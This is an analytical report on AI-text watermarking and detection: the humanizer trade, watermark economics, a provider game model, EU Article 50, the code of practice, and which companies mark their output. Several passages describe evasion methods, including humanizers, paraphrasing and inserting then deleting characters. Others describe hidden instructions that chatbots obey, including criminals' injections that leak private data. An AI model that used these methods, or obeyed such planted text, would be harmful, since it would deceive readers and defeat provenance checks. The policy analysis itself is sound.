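Many companies now sell this as a service, usually called a "humanizer". *DAMAGE* (2025), a paper by the detector company Pangram, traces the trade to a 2023 study, which found that a paraphrasing model could get AI text past detectors while preserving its meaning. Pangram examined 19 such tools, and *Triospect* (2026) lists 16. According to *Humanized but Still True?* (2026), monthly leaderboards compare 11 to 14 humanizers on the same texts and publish scores from five to seven commercial detectors.

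Karr and colleagues report that one seller, Undetectable AI, claims more than 22 million users and refunds the cost if a detector flags the result. The refund leaves little doubt that customers are paying to avoid detection. Some want to cheat, while others may have written the text themselves, perhaps with a little help, and fear a false accusation.

Humanizers can be very effective against detectors. Karr and colleagues ran AI-labelled rewrites of research abstracts through one version of Undetectable AI, and Pangram and GPTZero then each missed more than 96% of them. Without that step, Pangram had caught nearly all the abstracts that a model wrote from the full article. However, *Humanized but Still True?* points out that a humanizer can change a number, drop a name or reword a quotation while leaving the general meaning almost intact. Such errors may matter more to a company that publishes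 the text than to a student.

Retraining can restore detection, at least for a while. Pangram found in January 2025 that many existing detectors failed on humanized text. It then added humanized text to its training data and reported that, in its own tests, the new detector caught it while keeping false positives low. By August 2026, Karr and colleagues had found a humanizer that got past Pangram. Pangram could presumably train on that tool's output too, and the seller could respond with a new version.

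The delay matters less if someone keeps the text. A university could recheck an old thesis with a newer detector, but nobody can add a watermark to what a model wrote years ago. However, a detector trained to flag text that closely resembles human writing may also wrongly flag more people who wrote their own work.

Liu and colleagues describe another way to get a mark from a model whose provider doesn't apply one. Conference organisers could hide an instruction in each paper they send out for review. If a reviewer breaks the rules by giving the paper to a chatbot, the chatbot follows the instruction and writes a review with a detectable pattern. A teacher could do the same with an assignment. The method works with any model that obeys the instruction, but a careful cheat could find the hidden text and delete it, or retype the question.

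### How much a watermark can catch

The share of AI content that a watermark test catches is the product of three shares: how much content gets a mark, how much of that keeps it, and how much of what remains the detector finds. The following numbers are invented for illustration. Suppose providers mark 80% of AI content, 70% of that reaches the checker with its mark intact, and the detector finds 90% of the intact marks. The test then catches

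$$0.8 \times 0.7 \times 0.9 = 0.504$$

or about 50% of all AI content. Deceptive users are more likely to choose an unmarked model and to rewrite what they get. If only 30% of their content gets a mark and 30% of that survives, the result is

$$0.3 \times 0.3 \times 0.9 = 0.081$$

or about 8%. Among 1,000 AI-written posts, the platform would catch about 504. But if 50 of the 1,000 came from deceptive users, it would catch only about four of those.

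A better watermark detector would hardly change this. Even one that found every intact mark would catch only 9% of the deceptive users' content. If twice as much of their content carried a mark to begin with, the share caught would double from 8% to 16%, but that would require marks in the models these users choose.

A content detector could add much more, depending on how well it detects disguised text. If it caught half of what the watermark test missed, the two together would catch 54% of the deceptive users' content. If it caught only 4%, close to the most that Pangram or GPTZero could have caught of Karr and colleagues' humanized abstracts, the total would be about 12%.

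## Who gains and who loses from marking

A text watermark mostly benefits people other than the company that adds it. *LLM Watermarking as Big Data Provenance* (2026) points out that a provider may bear the costs of marking while others get the benefit of checking. A teacher who learns that a chatbot wrote an essay pays the provider nothing, and the student who hoped to hide it may be a subscriber. The person who wants to check a text usually pays for a content detector, and the AI provider doesn't have to do anything.

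### Providers and their customers

A watermark meets a legal duty and gives the provider something to show its critics, but the provider has to guard a key, run a detector and risk annoying its customers. Content detectors require nothing from the provider, but they too expose its customers' use of AI, and the provider can't correct the detectors' mistakes.

Customers get few direct benefits from a watermark. Liu and colleagues mention user-controlled provenance, which might suit a writer who wants to show where AI helped. The possible losses are more concrete. Vladislav Rajtmajer, a Czech freelance developer, feared that marked code could lead clients to question whose work it was or trigger penalty clauses in a contract, according to Business Insider reporting cited by 凤凰网科技.

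A watermark may be less of a loss than it seems for a customer who wants to hide AI use, because good content detectors already catch most unedited AI text, whether or not it is marked. Switching to an unmarked model does avoid the watermark, which is harder to explain away than a detector's result because nobody writes in the pattern of a secret key by accident.

That difference matters most to people writing in a second language. Some content detectors have wrongly flagged essays they wrote without any help. A watermark test should rarely do this, because the key's pattern doesn't depend on how plain the vocabulary is. But it could flag those who use AI to correct their English. Xie's *Silent Discrimination* examined 1,500 TOEFL essays with three levels of AI assistance and concluded that watermarks could disproportionately affect international students who use AI tools. The test would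 correctly detect AI use, but a teacher might wrongly conclude that the student had cheated.

### The people who check, and the people who evade

Readers gain directly from a watermark only if they can test for it or someone tests for them. Aadit Sheth, co-founder of a communications company, defended Claude's watermark by arguing that audiences should be able to tell whether words reflect a person's own thinking. Analysts at the research firm Gartner, quoted in ACS's *Anthropic's Claude to watermark AI-generated text*, expect the new transparency rules to make it harder to pass off AI content as one's own. Readers without access to the test benefit only from this deterrent effect. Any reader can use a paid or free content detector, but these detectors are more likely to be wrong about an unusual writer.

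A school or publisher gets stronger evidence from a watermark, but only about some providers' models, and it still has to interpret the result. Susser, Thickstun and Vidan (2026), in *From Forensics to Ecosystems*, warn that a professor who is told there is a 68% likelihood of AI content in an essay may be too confident that the student cheated. They think courts are better equipped, because lawyers can call experts to contest the evidence. Edwards (2026), in *Watermarks, Watermarks Everywhere, and not a Stop to Think?*, however, expects confusion among junior judges who lack the budget and training for forensic evidence.

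Marking can also harm publishers. According to Edwards, some fiction writers fear that a mark from partial use of Claude could ruin their reputation with readers who dislike AI writing.

Marks let platforms label content in bulk cheaply, but the labels can draw complaints. Susser and colleagues recall that Meta changed its labelling after users objected that the labels made authentic photographs they had only retouched with AI tools look wholly generated. Edwards cites a UK parliamentary briefing from earlier in 2026, which found that major platforms were using watermarks to label content but not yet to filter it. She worries that platforms will come to treat a mark, or the lack of one, as a sign that content is deceptive or untrue. A platform that filtered content with a detector would run the same risk, with more false alarms.

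A company that sells a content detector would lose business if every provider marked its text and let anyone check for the mark. Partial marking is much less of a threat, because customers still need to judge text from providers that don't mark theirs. Vendors might profit from partial marking. OpenAI staff once discussed giving the company's watermark detector to outside firms that help schools and businesses identify AI writing. A firm with that access could sell the watermark check and its own detector as one service.

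Watermarks slow down people who intend to deceive somewhat. Susser and colleagues argue that even skilled attackers would find it complicated to disable watermarks at scale. That seems more plausible for video than for text, since a short script can send thousands of posts through a paraphrasing model. But deceivers gain if readers start to assume that unmarked text is human. They also gain in court if, as Edwards predicts, lawyers point to removal tools to cast doubt on watermarks as proof. However, a client's case could suffer if investigators find that the client used such a tool.

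### The watermark that OpenAI held back

OpenAI worried about losing customers long before the law required marking. Its first text watermark, which grew out of Aaronson's proposal, was still unreleased when the Wall Street Journal reported on it in August 2024. According to The Decoder's summary of that report, *OpenAI has a "highly accurate" ChatGPT text detector* (2024), the company had discussed the project for about two years, the tool had been ready for about one, and releasing it was "just a matter of pressing a button". It was reportedly 99.9% effective given enough text. That figure can't be compared with the detection rates for textGrain, the watermark OpenAI launched in 2026, because the summary gives neither a text length nor a false positive rate.

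OpenAI surveyed opinion on AI detection in April 2023, according to a Journal passage quoted by Willison (2024). In a worldwide survey, people supported the idea of an AI detection tool by four to one. In a separate survey of ChatGPT users, 69% believed such technology would lead to false accusations, and nearly 30% said they would use ChatGPT less if it added watermarks and a rival didn't.

The two surveys can easily both be right, because people like the idea of checking other people's text, and the second survey asked ChatGPT users about a check on their own. The 30% figure also doesn't mean that OpenAI stood to lose 30% of its business. If those users had been average users and had each cut their use by a fifth, total use would have fallen by 6%. People are also poor at predicting how they will respond to a change they haven't experienced.

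In public, OpenAI gave different reasons. An August update to *Understanding the source of what we see and hear online* (2024) described the watermark as highly accurate but easy to defeat. Translation or rewriting by another model would weaken it. A user could also ask ChatGPT to put a special character between every two words and then delete those characters. The text the detector checks would then have different tokens from the text the model generated.

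The update also discussed possible stigma for non-native English speakers and the number of false flags that even a low error rate would produce across a large volume of text. According to the update, the company prioritized audio and images because they were widely considered riskier than text.

These weaknesses were real, but ease of removal can't fully explain the delay, because earlier that year OpenAI had begun attaching C2PA records to its pictures while acknowledging that people could remove them. The Decoder thought business concerns were the likely reason. OpenAI could mark only its own models' text, so without an industry standard, marking might drive users to rivals and still not solve the wider problem. Willison reached the same view, calling watermarks "both ineffective and a competitive disadvantage" for a company whose rivals don't use them.

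The Journal's account of internal discussions fits that reading. In June 2024, OpenAI staff decided to look at less controversial alternatives. They also wanted a plan by the autumn for influencing public opinion and legislation. Without one, they feared, the company could lose its "credibility as responsible actors".

### The reaction to Claude's watermark

In August 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude's text would carry a mark. ChatGPT's text did not yet carry one, so the situation resembled the one in OpenAI's survey question. MIDiA Research's *Do watermarks spell the end of AI content proliferation?* noted that half of all consumers used ChatGPT, so most people who wanted an unmarked alternative already knew of one. The resemblance was only partial, because Anthropic also told its customers that other major developers would be adding watermarks.

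Besides fearing exposure, users objected to the rule's reach beyond the EU. One asked on X why a paying customer outside the EU should have to accept the mark. Anthropic explained that it didn't yet have a durable way to limit the watermark by region. Santiago Alessandro Rivera Martínez, who founded a digital agency, took the change as a warning against building a business on one supplier's software, since the supplier can change the terms.

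According to Stanciuc, the Paris entrepreneur Guillaume Meyer objected that the method "treats authorship as a binary thing". Meyer supports attribution but thinks that text Claude wrote and text it helped edit shouldn't carry the same mark. Edwards replies that Anthropic has been open about what a positive result means, and that other people's misreadings are a problem of social norms. This may be fair to Anthropic, but it doesn't help a novelist whose readers draw the wrong conclusion.

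Some of the people who complained probably had little to fear. Several wrote code for clients, and code often leaves the generator too little choice in what to write next to embed a detectable watermark.

There is little evidence that users left. Besides the posts on X, it consists mainly of four interviews by Business Insider, and only some of the interviewees showed confirmation that they had cancelled. For comparison, Anthropic had 300,000 business customers in September 2025. Stevan Bogosavljević, an engineer quoted in the coverage, had cancelled in July over service quality and access to the best models, and said the watermark only confirmed the decision.

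People often post about cancelling at other times too. Fortune (2026) reported in April that several heavy users said they had cancelled over performance problems with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Gizmodo's *Anthropic Explains Its Watermark System as Some Claude Users Loudly Revolt* suggested that the August cancellations might be "a blip", and found that some people who cited the watermark also cited an unrelated news story about the chief executive's family.

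Subscription Insider's *Claude Users Cancel Paid Subscriptions Over New AI Watermark* treats Anthropic's statement that cancellations had not risen as an important limit on the story. But Anthropic made that statement within days of the announcement, and it doesn't cover people who later let a subscription lapse or never took one out. In mid-September, InternetUA's *Claude втрачає платних користувачів* (2026) still listed hidden marking among the main reasons for discontent with Claude, alongside usage limits and missing features, but gave no numbers.

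None of these accounts contains data that show or rule out a lasting loss of users. Anthropic marks text worldwide, so it can't compare marked countries with unmarked ones. OpenAI could, because it began by marking ChatGPT's text only in the EU. If use there fell relative to similar countries after October 2026, that would be much better evidence of a loss than posts on X.

Interest in removing the watermark is better documented than users leaving. American searches for "AI watermark remover" rose 60% in a week, and Meyer's removal tool received thousands of stars on GitHub. People can star a project with one click and often do it to bookmark the page, so the stars indicate curiosity or sympathy more than use. Meyer built the first version of the tool in about five hours. The tool deletes hidden characters and metadata, which doesn't affect Claude's text watermark, and then rewrites the text,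 which may well disrupt the watermark but isn't guaranteed to.

### A game between two providers

A simple game models a provider's fear of being the only one to mark its text. Two providers each decide whether to mark. The payoffs in the table are invented for illustration, and higher numbers are better.

| | Rival marks | Rival doesn't mark |
|---|---|---|
| Company marks | Company 2, rival 2 | Company −3, rival 5 |
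| Company doesn't mark | Company 5, rival −3 | Company 0, rival 0 |

If the rival marks its text, the company gets 2 by marking and 5 by not marking. If the rival doesn't mark, the company gets −3 by marking and 0 by not marking. Either way, the company is better off by 3 without the watermark, and so is the rival. The result is a prisoner's dilemma in which both leave their text unmarked and get 0, although each would get 2 if both marked.

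A law can change the outcome by penalising companies that don't mark. What counts is the expected penalty, the chance $q$ of a fine multiplied by its size $F$. Marking becomes the better choice, whatever the rival does, when

$$qF > 3$$

A fine of 30 with a one-in-five chance of being imposed has an expected cost of 6. A company that doesn't mark then gets −1 if its rival marks and −6 if its rival doesn't, while a company that marks gets 2 or −3. Both companies therefore mark, and each gets 2.

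The result is weaker if the rival is outside the law's reach, because it faces no penalty and so doesn't mark. The company that faces the penalty still marks, since −3 is better than −6. But it is worse off than it was without the law, while its rival gets 5. It therefore has reason to lobby against the law, confine the watermark to one region, or leave the market if it would lose less than 3 by leaving. Customers who most want to avoid a mark can move to the rival, so less AI text carries one. An open-weight model that people run at home has much the same effect.

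Companies that compete for years might manage without a penalty if each marks only as long as the other does. Let $\delta$ be the weight a company gives to next year's payoff relative to this year's. Marking together indefinitely is worth $2/(1-\delta)$, while breaking ranks earns 5 once and nothing afterwards. Cooperation pays when

$$\frac{2}{1-\delta} \ge 5$$

which means a $\delta$ of at least 0.6. But each company must be able to see whether the other is really marking, which is difficult when rivals keep their keys and settings secret. A third company that never joins could also take customers from both.

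How well the game describes real companies depends mostly on the −3 for marking alone. Google was marking Gemini's text by 2024, before the EU rules applied, and Edwards finds it strange that this caused no comparable protest. Perhaps few users noticed. The lack of protest and the weak evidence of cancellations in 2026 suggest that a company that marks alone may lose less than OpenAI's survey implied.

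### Reasons to mark without a law

Marking also gives a provider some benefits that it doesn't have to share. In the game, a private benefit worth 1 would lower the expected penalty needed from 3 to 2, and one worth more than 3 would make the law unnecessary.

Keeping a model's own output out of its training data is the clearest example. Liu and colleagues list this among the narrow uses in which text watermarks could gain traction. Suppose a provider collects 100 million web documents, of which 5 million carry its mark, and its test detects 80% of the marked documents but wrongly flags 1% of the rest. Filtering removes 4 million marked documents and 950,000 unmarked ones, which cuts the marked share from 5% to about 1%. Wrongly discarding 1% of the usable documents does little harm, but the same error rate would be unacceptable in a test used to accuse students of cheating.

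A provider can use its key to detect only its own text, so a company that wants to exclude AI writing in general also needs its rivals' tests or a content detector. A provider that keeps logs of its output might be able to find copies without using a watermark. Watermarks can also help a provider show that a competitor trained a model on its answers.

Business customers may give AI providers another reason to mark output. Susser and colleagues expect companies that buy AI services to welcome marks, because they want to know how much their staff use the service and what value it brings. A provider might hesitate to reveal that a customer gets little from its product, but would probably add marks if the customer wanted them. Employees are more likely to resist marking.

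The same paper warns that the value of tracing content to individual accounts might eventually become the economic incentive for adopting watermarks widely. Susser and colleagues consider this far more realistic for pictures and video than for text, which usually has too little room for a strong mark that identifies an account. If a provider broke a promise like Anthropic's not to identify users, its customers would have a much better reason to leave than they had in August.

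### Letting a trusted party ask for the mark

Liu and colleagues blame the slow adoption of text watermarks on conflicting incentives among providers, platforms and users. They identify three barriers: competitive risk, control of the detection tools, and attribution problems. The events of 2026 fit this explanation fairly well. A common legal duty reduced the competitive risk, but the other two barriers remained. Providers still decide who can use the text detectors, and much of the anger at Anthropic was about attribution, particularly of text that a person had written and Claude had edited.

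For some settings, Liu and colleagues propose that a trusted party, such as a teacher or conference organiser, hide a marking instruction in a document. They argue that this aligns everyone's interests because ordinary users lose no quality, the teacher can test for the mark without the provider's key, and the provider stays neutral by following the instruction it receives.

Providers may not stay neutral. Criminals also hide instructions in web pages and emails, for example to make an AI assistant reveal private data. Providers therefore have good reason to train their models to ignore commands that the user didn't write, and a model that learns this well may ignore the teacher's too. A provider could make an exception for marking instructions, but it would then knowingly help catch its own customers, which is much of the reason ordinary watermarks were commercially awkward.

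The method also needs a document that the trusted party controls. It could work for peer review or homework, but not for fake product reviews, because no trusted party gives the writer a document to work from. Liu and colleagues accept this restriction and recommend designing marks for particular fields instead of seeking one that suits everyone.

### Marks that satisfy the law and little else

Requiring a watermark doesn't guarantee a useful one. Nemecek, Jiang and Ayday argue in *Watermarking Without Standards Is Not AI Governance* (2025) that companies have strong incentives to choose symbolic compliance. Announcing a watermark is an inexpensive way to improve a company's reputation, even if nobody can verify how well the watermark works. A robust, auditable system is more expensive and harder to secure, because open detectors help attackers and closed ones need secure infrastructure.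 The company may also lose users by moving first, and a later government may drop the rules it built the system to meet.

To include this problem in the game, suppose a strong watermark still costs a company 3, but a faint one that few detectors can read costs only 1. If the regulator checks only that some mark exists, the faint one is enough to avoid the whole penalty. Both companies then use faint marks and obey the law, but readers gain almost nothing.

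To show how much marks vary in quality, Nemecek and colleagues made five samples with each of four published systems, then made two versions of each sample with different everyday edits. For text and sound, the detectors found 9 of the 10 originals but only 1 of the 20 edited versions. For pictures and video, they found all 10 originals and 19 of the 20 edited versions. The samples are far too few to estimate detection rates, and the edits weren't equally severe, since the text edits were a full paraphrase and a summary. The test does show that a legal requirement for a "robust" mark means little until someone specifies which edits the mark must survive.

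We can infer less about motives. A text watermark that disappears under paraphrasing may be the best that a sincere company can build. Anthropic's experience also fits the argument badly in one respect, because its announcement drew a public protest as well as any credit for good behaviour. But even a company with good motives may choose a fainter mark when customers dislike strong ones and nobody measures the difference.

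Nemecek and colleagues would therefore combine technical standards, independent audits and enforcement. They point to cryptographic software in the United States as a precedent. There, accredited private laboratories test each product against a published standard, a government agency validates the results, and government buyers can require validated products. For watermarks, this would tie the penalty to how well the mark works, so using a faint mark would no longer be an easy way to avoid it. It wouldn't help with rivals outside the law's reach, and a stricter standard might make those rivals more attractive.

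### Counting AI text instead of accusing writers

Susser and colleagues would reduce the conflict by using watermarks to measure how common AI-generated content is across a whole group or service. They compare this to testing a city's wastewater for a disease, which shows how far the disease has spread without testing any one person. A university could measure how much of its students' work is AI-generated and change its assessments in response, without prosecuting anyone. A music service could measure how much AI-generated music it hosts.

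A weak watermark may be good enough for this. Suppose a test has a true positive rate $t$ and a false positive rate $f$, and flags a share $s$ of all the essays. The share that is really marked is about

$$\frac{s-f}{t-f}$$

If the test catches 40% of marked essays, wrongly flags 1% of the others and flags 880 of 10,000 essays, the estimated share of marked essays is $(0.088-0.01)/(0.40-0.01)$, or 20%. With 10,000 essays, the 95% margin of sampling error is about 1.4 percentage points either way. The same test would be little use for clearing an individual student, because it misses most marked essays.

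But the calculation requires knowing $t$. Susser and colleagues say that watermark detection is largely calibrated by construction, because the same system inserts the mark and looks for it. This is reasonable for false positives but not for true positives, which depend on how much students edit. If editing had cut the true positive rate to 20% without the university's knowledge, the real share of marked essays would be 41%, about twice the estimate. The estimate would also miss all essays from unmarked models. Content detectors can produce such estimates too, as GPTZero did for admissions essays. They cover more models, but their error rates are harder to determine.

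Susser and colleagues expect less resistance to this use, and less effort to strip the marks, because nobody gets punished for an individual result. They have not tested this. Much depends on whether people believe they won't be punished. A university that has scored 10,000 essays to get a total could later look up one student's score, unless an outside body did the scoring and returned only the total.

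The promise would also bind only the institution that made it. Rajtmajer worried about what a client might find in delivered code, which a university's restraint would not prevent. As long as the same mark can serve both purposes, a customer has to consider everyone who might one day have access to the detector.

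## What the law requires and which companies now mark their output

Before EU law required marking, most image generators left their pictures unmarked. In *Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated content*, Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig (2025) tested 50 popular systems. They found machine-readable marks (metadata or a watermark) in pictures from 19 systems (38%), five of which marked only some of their pictures.

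The Maastricht University researchers chose ten systems on Hugging Face, 30 apps and websites that ranked high in Apple's App Store or Google Search, and ten companies that run their own models. They asked each system for at least two pictures, one of a PhD student and one of Donald Trump in a McDonald's. If a system refused to draw Trump, they asked for a flood in Maastricht instead. They read the documentation and any public code, inspected the pictures' metadata, and ran a C2PA checker and two watermark detectors, one from Google and one from an open-source library.

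| Type of system | Tested | Machine-readable mark found | Of those, only in some pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company running its own model | 10 | 8 | 0 |
| App or website using another developer's model through an API | 15 | 6 | 3 |
| System on Hugging Face | 10 | 2 | 1 |
| App or website offering another developer's model under its own brand | 15 | 3 | 1 |

The marking rate was 80% for companies with their own models and 28% for the rest. The overall rate of 38% is generous because it includes marks that are easy to lose. Of the 19 systems that marked their output, 11 relied on metadata and had no watermark that the researchers could detect, seven had only a watermark, and Google's Gemini had both. None combined a signed C2PA record with a detectable watermark, as the EU's code of practice now favours. Some systems may have used watermarks that neither detector could read.

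Visible labels were rarer. Four systems (8%) automatically put one on every picture. Another five had labels that users could avoid, in three cases by paying for a better plan. If people pay to remove a label, a company has a reason not to require one.

Marks used by a model's developer were also often missing from apps built on that model. Stability AI and Black Forest Labs, which supplied most of the outside models the apps named, used a public watermarking library in some of their own systems. Rijsbosch and colleagues could not find that watermark in many apps that used these companies' models. They also found no mark in pictures from the five popular models they ran through Hugging Face's built-in demo page.

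### Who has to mark under Article 50

Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video to mark the output in a form that software can read, so that others can detect that AI made it. The marking must be "effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as this is technically feasible", and providers may take into account the type of content, the cost and the state of the art. The Act's preamble suggests watermarks, metadata, cryptographic records, logging and fingerprints, alone or in combination.

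The article sets no minimum detection rate. A provider whose text watermark misses one short passage in five can argue that nobody could do much better at a reasonable cost. That argument will weaken if rivals show that stronger watermarks work in real products. The interoperability requirement looks harder for today's text watermarks to meet, because each company's detector reads only that company's mark.

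The duty does not apply when a system only assists with standard editing or leaves the user's material substantially unchanged. Anthropic marks all text from its supported models anyway, and Axios points out that a press release Claude only tidied up could therefore carry the mark.

Article 50(4) separately requires businesses that use a generator to visibly label deepfakes and AI-generated text that informs the public on matters of public interest. Text is exempt if a person has reviewed it and somebody takes editorial responsibility for it. A newspaper with human editors can therefore often publish AI-written text without a visible label, even if the text still carries the provider's hidden mark.

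The marking duty began on 2 August 2026. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, gave systems already on the EU market until 2 December to comply (Ball, 2026, *Your AI Content Is Getting a Hidden Watermark*). Most of the chatbots and image generators that people used that summer qualified for the extension.

A provider that doesn't comply risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026). A company with a turnover of €10 billion could therefore owe up to €300 million. The EU considers some content too harmful for marking to be enough. On 2 December it banned AI systems that make realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their explicit consent, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of turnover.

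The duty falls on whoever offers a usable system under its own name, not on the developer of a model as such. OpenAI develops the models and runs ChatGPT, so it is clearly bound. A small company that builds a drawing app on another developer's model is bound as the provider of the app, even though the developer might find it much easier to add a mark. On Hugging Face, it is often unclear who the provider is, because the site supplies the page where people try a model but does not control the model itself.

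The law also binds providers outside the EU if people in the EU use their systems. This matters for enforcement because Rijsbosch and colleagues could trace only three of the 40 systems outside Hugging Face to a provider based in an EU country.

Article 50 does not exempt free and open-source systems, so the Apache Software Foundation's *EU AI Act and copyright* calls it the provision most relevant to the foundation's contributors. But a developer who only publishes a model's weights has not offered a system and so has no duty to mark output, and neither does a person who runs those weights at home. This leaves a gap for users who want unmarked output and have a suitable computer.

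Rijsbosch and colleagues suggest two ways to move more of the burden to the large developers. The Commission could treat a company that sells ready-to-use access to a model as the provider of a system. Or it could classify the most advanced image models as posing a systemic risk, which would oblige their developers to take measures such as robust watermarking. Either change would reach many apps at once, because so many depend on a handful of models, but it would do little about copies of open models that people have already downloaded.

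### What companies promise by signing the code

The Act leaves the practical details of marking open. Six independent experts wrote a code of practice to fill them in, with more than 187 participants from industry, universities, civil society, rights holders and EU governments. The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* says that signing is voluntary and adds no duties beyond the Act. The Commission published the final text on 10 June 2026, 53 days before the law took effect.

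Providers who sign the code promise to combine at least two kinds of marking where necessary, according to the law firm Jones Day (2026). The main two are digitally signed metadata and an imperceptible watermark. Fingerprinting and logging are optional, as CEPIC (2026), an association of picture agencies, notes. The code doesn't name a format for the signed metadata, but IPTC (2026) concludes that only C2PA meets the code's criteria.

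The words "where necessary" presumably allow chat text to carry only a watermark, as Anthropic's does, because chat text has no file to hold a signed record. A national authority might be stricter about, for example, a long report that a user downloads as a document.

Signatories also promise to make their marks as hard to remove as they can. According to ArentFox Schiff's *AI Is Watermarking Its Own Words*, providers' terms of service must forbid users to remove the watermark. This gives a provider grounds to close the account of someone who strips marks from thousands of articles. It won't help much against a student who rewords one essay, because the provider is unlikely to find out.

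Providers must also offer a way to detect their marks. Munch (2026), in *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, adds that the results must be easy for ordinary people to understand. According to Jones Day, deployers, users, authorities, researchers, civil society, media organisations and others with a legitimate reason should be able to check content. OpenAI and Anthropic nevertheless keep their text detectors closed to the general public, so they evidently think the promise lets them be somewhat selective about who gets access. Ball calls the outcome "Machine-Only Transparency", because someone who receives a marked picture in a group chat learns nothing from the mark unless software reads it and reports the result.

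The code gives content detectors a smaller role. Munch writes that signatories may include a "forensic detection mechanism", which usually means a method that looks for traces in the content itself and doesn't need a mark. Because this is optional, a provider can keep its commitments under the code without ever testing unmarked content. Companies that make marking or detection tools can also sign the code, although the legal duty doesn't apply to them.

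For open-weight models, the most useful measure would be a watermark that the model itself produces, whatever software runs it. The Portuguese law firm PLMJ reports that the code recommends building the watermark into the model, and model developers may sign it even if they run no system themselves. Requiring this for text would be hard to justify at present, because the built-in watermarks that researchers have tested fade when users train a model further.

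Signatories also agree to test their marks and detectors before putting a system on the market, document how they comply, train the relevant staff and cooperate with the authorities. In return, the authorities will focus on whether signatories follow the code. A provider that prefers another method must show the national authorities that the method is adequate.

### California and China

California's AI Transparency Act covers images, video and audio but not text. Providers whose systems have more than a million monthly users must put hidden information about the content's origin into it, give users the option of a visible label, and offer the public a free checking tool. Each violation can cost $5,000 a day. The law was due to start in January 2026, but a 2025 amendment moved it to 2 August 2026, the same day as the EU's law. The amendment also requires large platforms to show users the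 origin data they find in content, starting in January 2027.

The free checking tool is the biggest difference from practice in Europe, where the companies choose who may test text. California's law may explain why OpenAI's public checker handles images and audio, which the law covers, but not chat text, which it doesn't. OpenAI added audio on 31 July 2026, two days before both laws were due to apply, but hasn't cited either law as the reason.

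China's labelling measures took effect on 1 September 2025, eleven months before the EU's duty, and they cover text. Providers must generally add a label that people can see or hear, and put a hidden one in the file's metadata. The measures encourage watermarks but don't require them, so text copied out of a file can easily lose its hidden label.

Chinese platforms have to check uploads for these metadata labels. If a platform finds no label but detects other signs of AI generation, it should tell users that the content is suspected to be AI-made. China's rules therefore give content detectors a role that the EU leaves optional.

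A watermark can also matter in copyright law, which doesn't require one. The US Copyright Office tells applicants to disclose AI-generated material and describe what the human author contributed, and it does not protect work made solely from text prompts. The law firm ArentFox Schiff expects that a watermark could become evidence in a dispute over who wrote something.

### Which marks are in use

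The software news site InfoQ (2026) reports that Google has built SynthID into the systems that run Gemini and that Meta applies C2PA metadata. Meta has said it also uses an invisible watermark, but it had not released a detector for the watermark when Rijsbosch and colleagues wrote. The entries for Microsoft's and Mistral's images come from the Maastricht tests in 2025, and either company may have added more marking since. The OpenAI and Anthropic entries come mainly from those companies' statements.

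| Company | Content and mark | Where it applies | Who can check it | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Text: SynthID-Text | Gemini | Whoever has access to Google's key or detector | In use since 2024 |
| Google | Images and video: SynthID | Google's own generators | For images, users of a Google Cloud tool | In use |
| OpenAI | Images: C2PA and SynthID | ChatGPT, Codex and the API | Anyone, on a web page or through an API | In use; SynthID since May 2026 |
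| OpenAI | Audio: SynthID | Supported audio from OpenAI's tools | Anyone, on a web page or through an API | In use since July 2026 |
| OpenAI | Text: textGrain | ChatGPT and Codex, for eligible users in the EU, on by default | Approved researchers and expert organisations | Announced on 5 October; arrival unconfirmed |
| OpenAI | Text: textGrain | Selected models on the API, worldwide, off by default | Approved researchers and expert organisations | Available since 5 October |
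| Anthropic | Text: a version of SynthID-Text | All supported Claude models, worldwide, on by default | Eligible organisations and some business customers | In use |
| Anthropic | Files: C2PA | Supported file types that Claude creates | Anyone | In use |
| Meta | Images: metadata and a watermark | Meta's own generators | Anyone for the metadata; Meta for the watermark | In use |
| Microsoft | Images: C2PA | Bing Image Creator | Anyone with a C2PA checker | Found in the 2025 test |
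| Mistral | Images: C2PA | Le Chat | Anyone with a C2PA checker | Found in the 2025 test |
| Mistral | Text: Keyrings | Unclear | Unclear | Announced on 2 December |

OpenAI's text marking affects more people than any other entry, but its status is the least certain. On 5 October 2026, OpenAI promised to mark text from ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex for EU users on all plans "over the coming weeks". Rijo notes that OpenAI's documents don't say what makes a user's text eligible. The Japanese company TIMEWELL (2026) checked on 6 November and could not confirm that the mark had reached individual users. This was only one firm's check, nearly a month before the legal deadline, and OpenAI may well have finished the rollout since.

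OpenAI said the regional start gives it "room to learn from real-world use and feedback". It was also working with cloud companies to mark text from the OpenAI models they offer. OpenAI lets customers of its own API choose whether to mark text, and they can decide how a watermark fits their legal duties.

That choice fits how Article 50 divides responsibility, because a customer that builds its own product on OpenAI's model may be that product's provider. But it could also repeat what the Maastricht researchers saw in image apps, where the model developer's marks often failed to reach the apps built on the model. OpenAI's guidance for business customers, *EU AI Act*, describes the marks in its content, such as C2PA and SynthID, as easy to carry forward "without additional investment". A small app company that gets its text through the API still has to know that the text watermark exists and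 switch it on.

Anthropic leaves less to its customers. By the beginning of December it listed 19 Claude models that support its text watermark, going back to Opus 3. Most people who use Claude through another company's product should therefore receive marked text, whether or not that company has considered Article 50. Anthropic still advises its business customers to determine what the law requires of their own products.

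Anthropic's stated rules for access to its text detector are broader than OpenAI's. Eligible groups include law enforcement, educational organisations, European civil society groups and some business customers that have to check marks on their own output. OpenAI decides on applications case by case and says it is cautious because of the risk of missed watermarks and false positives.

Mistral's text watermark is hard to place in the table. The company announced Keyrings on the day the grace period ended. The method is published and has good test results, but that doesn't establish that every customer's text now carries the mark. Meta has published two versions of TextSeal, but that doesn't establish that all text from its models is marked either.

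### Who has signed and who hasn't

About 190 organisations had signed the code by the end of July 2026, and 266 by 18 November, according to the European Commission. Of the 266, 103 signed the section for providers and 219 signed the section for businesses that use AI systems, so 56 signed both. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and Cohere have signed the provider section. Black Forest Labs has also signed it, and many of the apps in the Maastricht sample used its image models.

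Amazon, Apple and Adobe are not on the November list, and neither are the image companies Midjourney and Stability AI or the voice company ElevenLabs. The list also lacks xAI, which developed Grok, and the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Alibaba and ByteDance. The best open-weight models are Chinese, so the absence of their developers matters more than it would have a few years ago.

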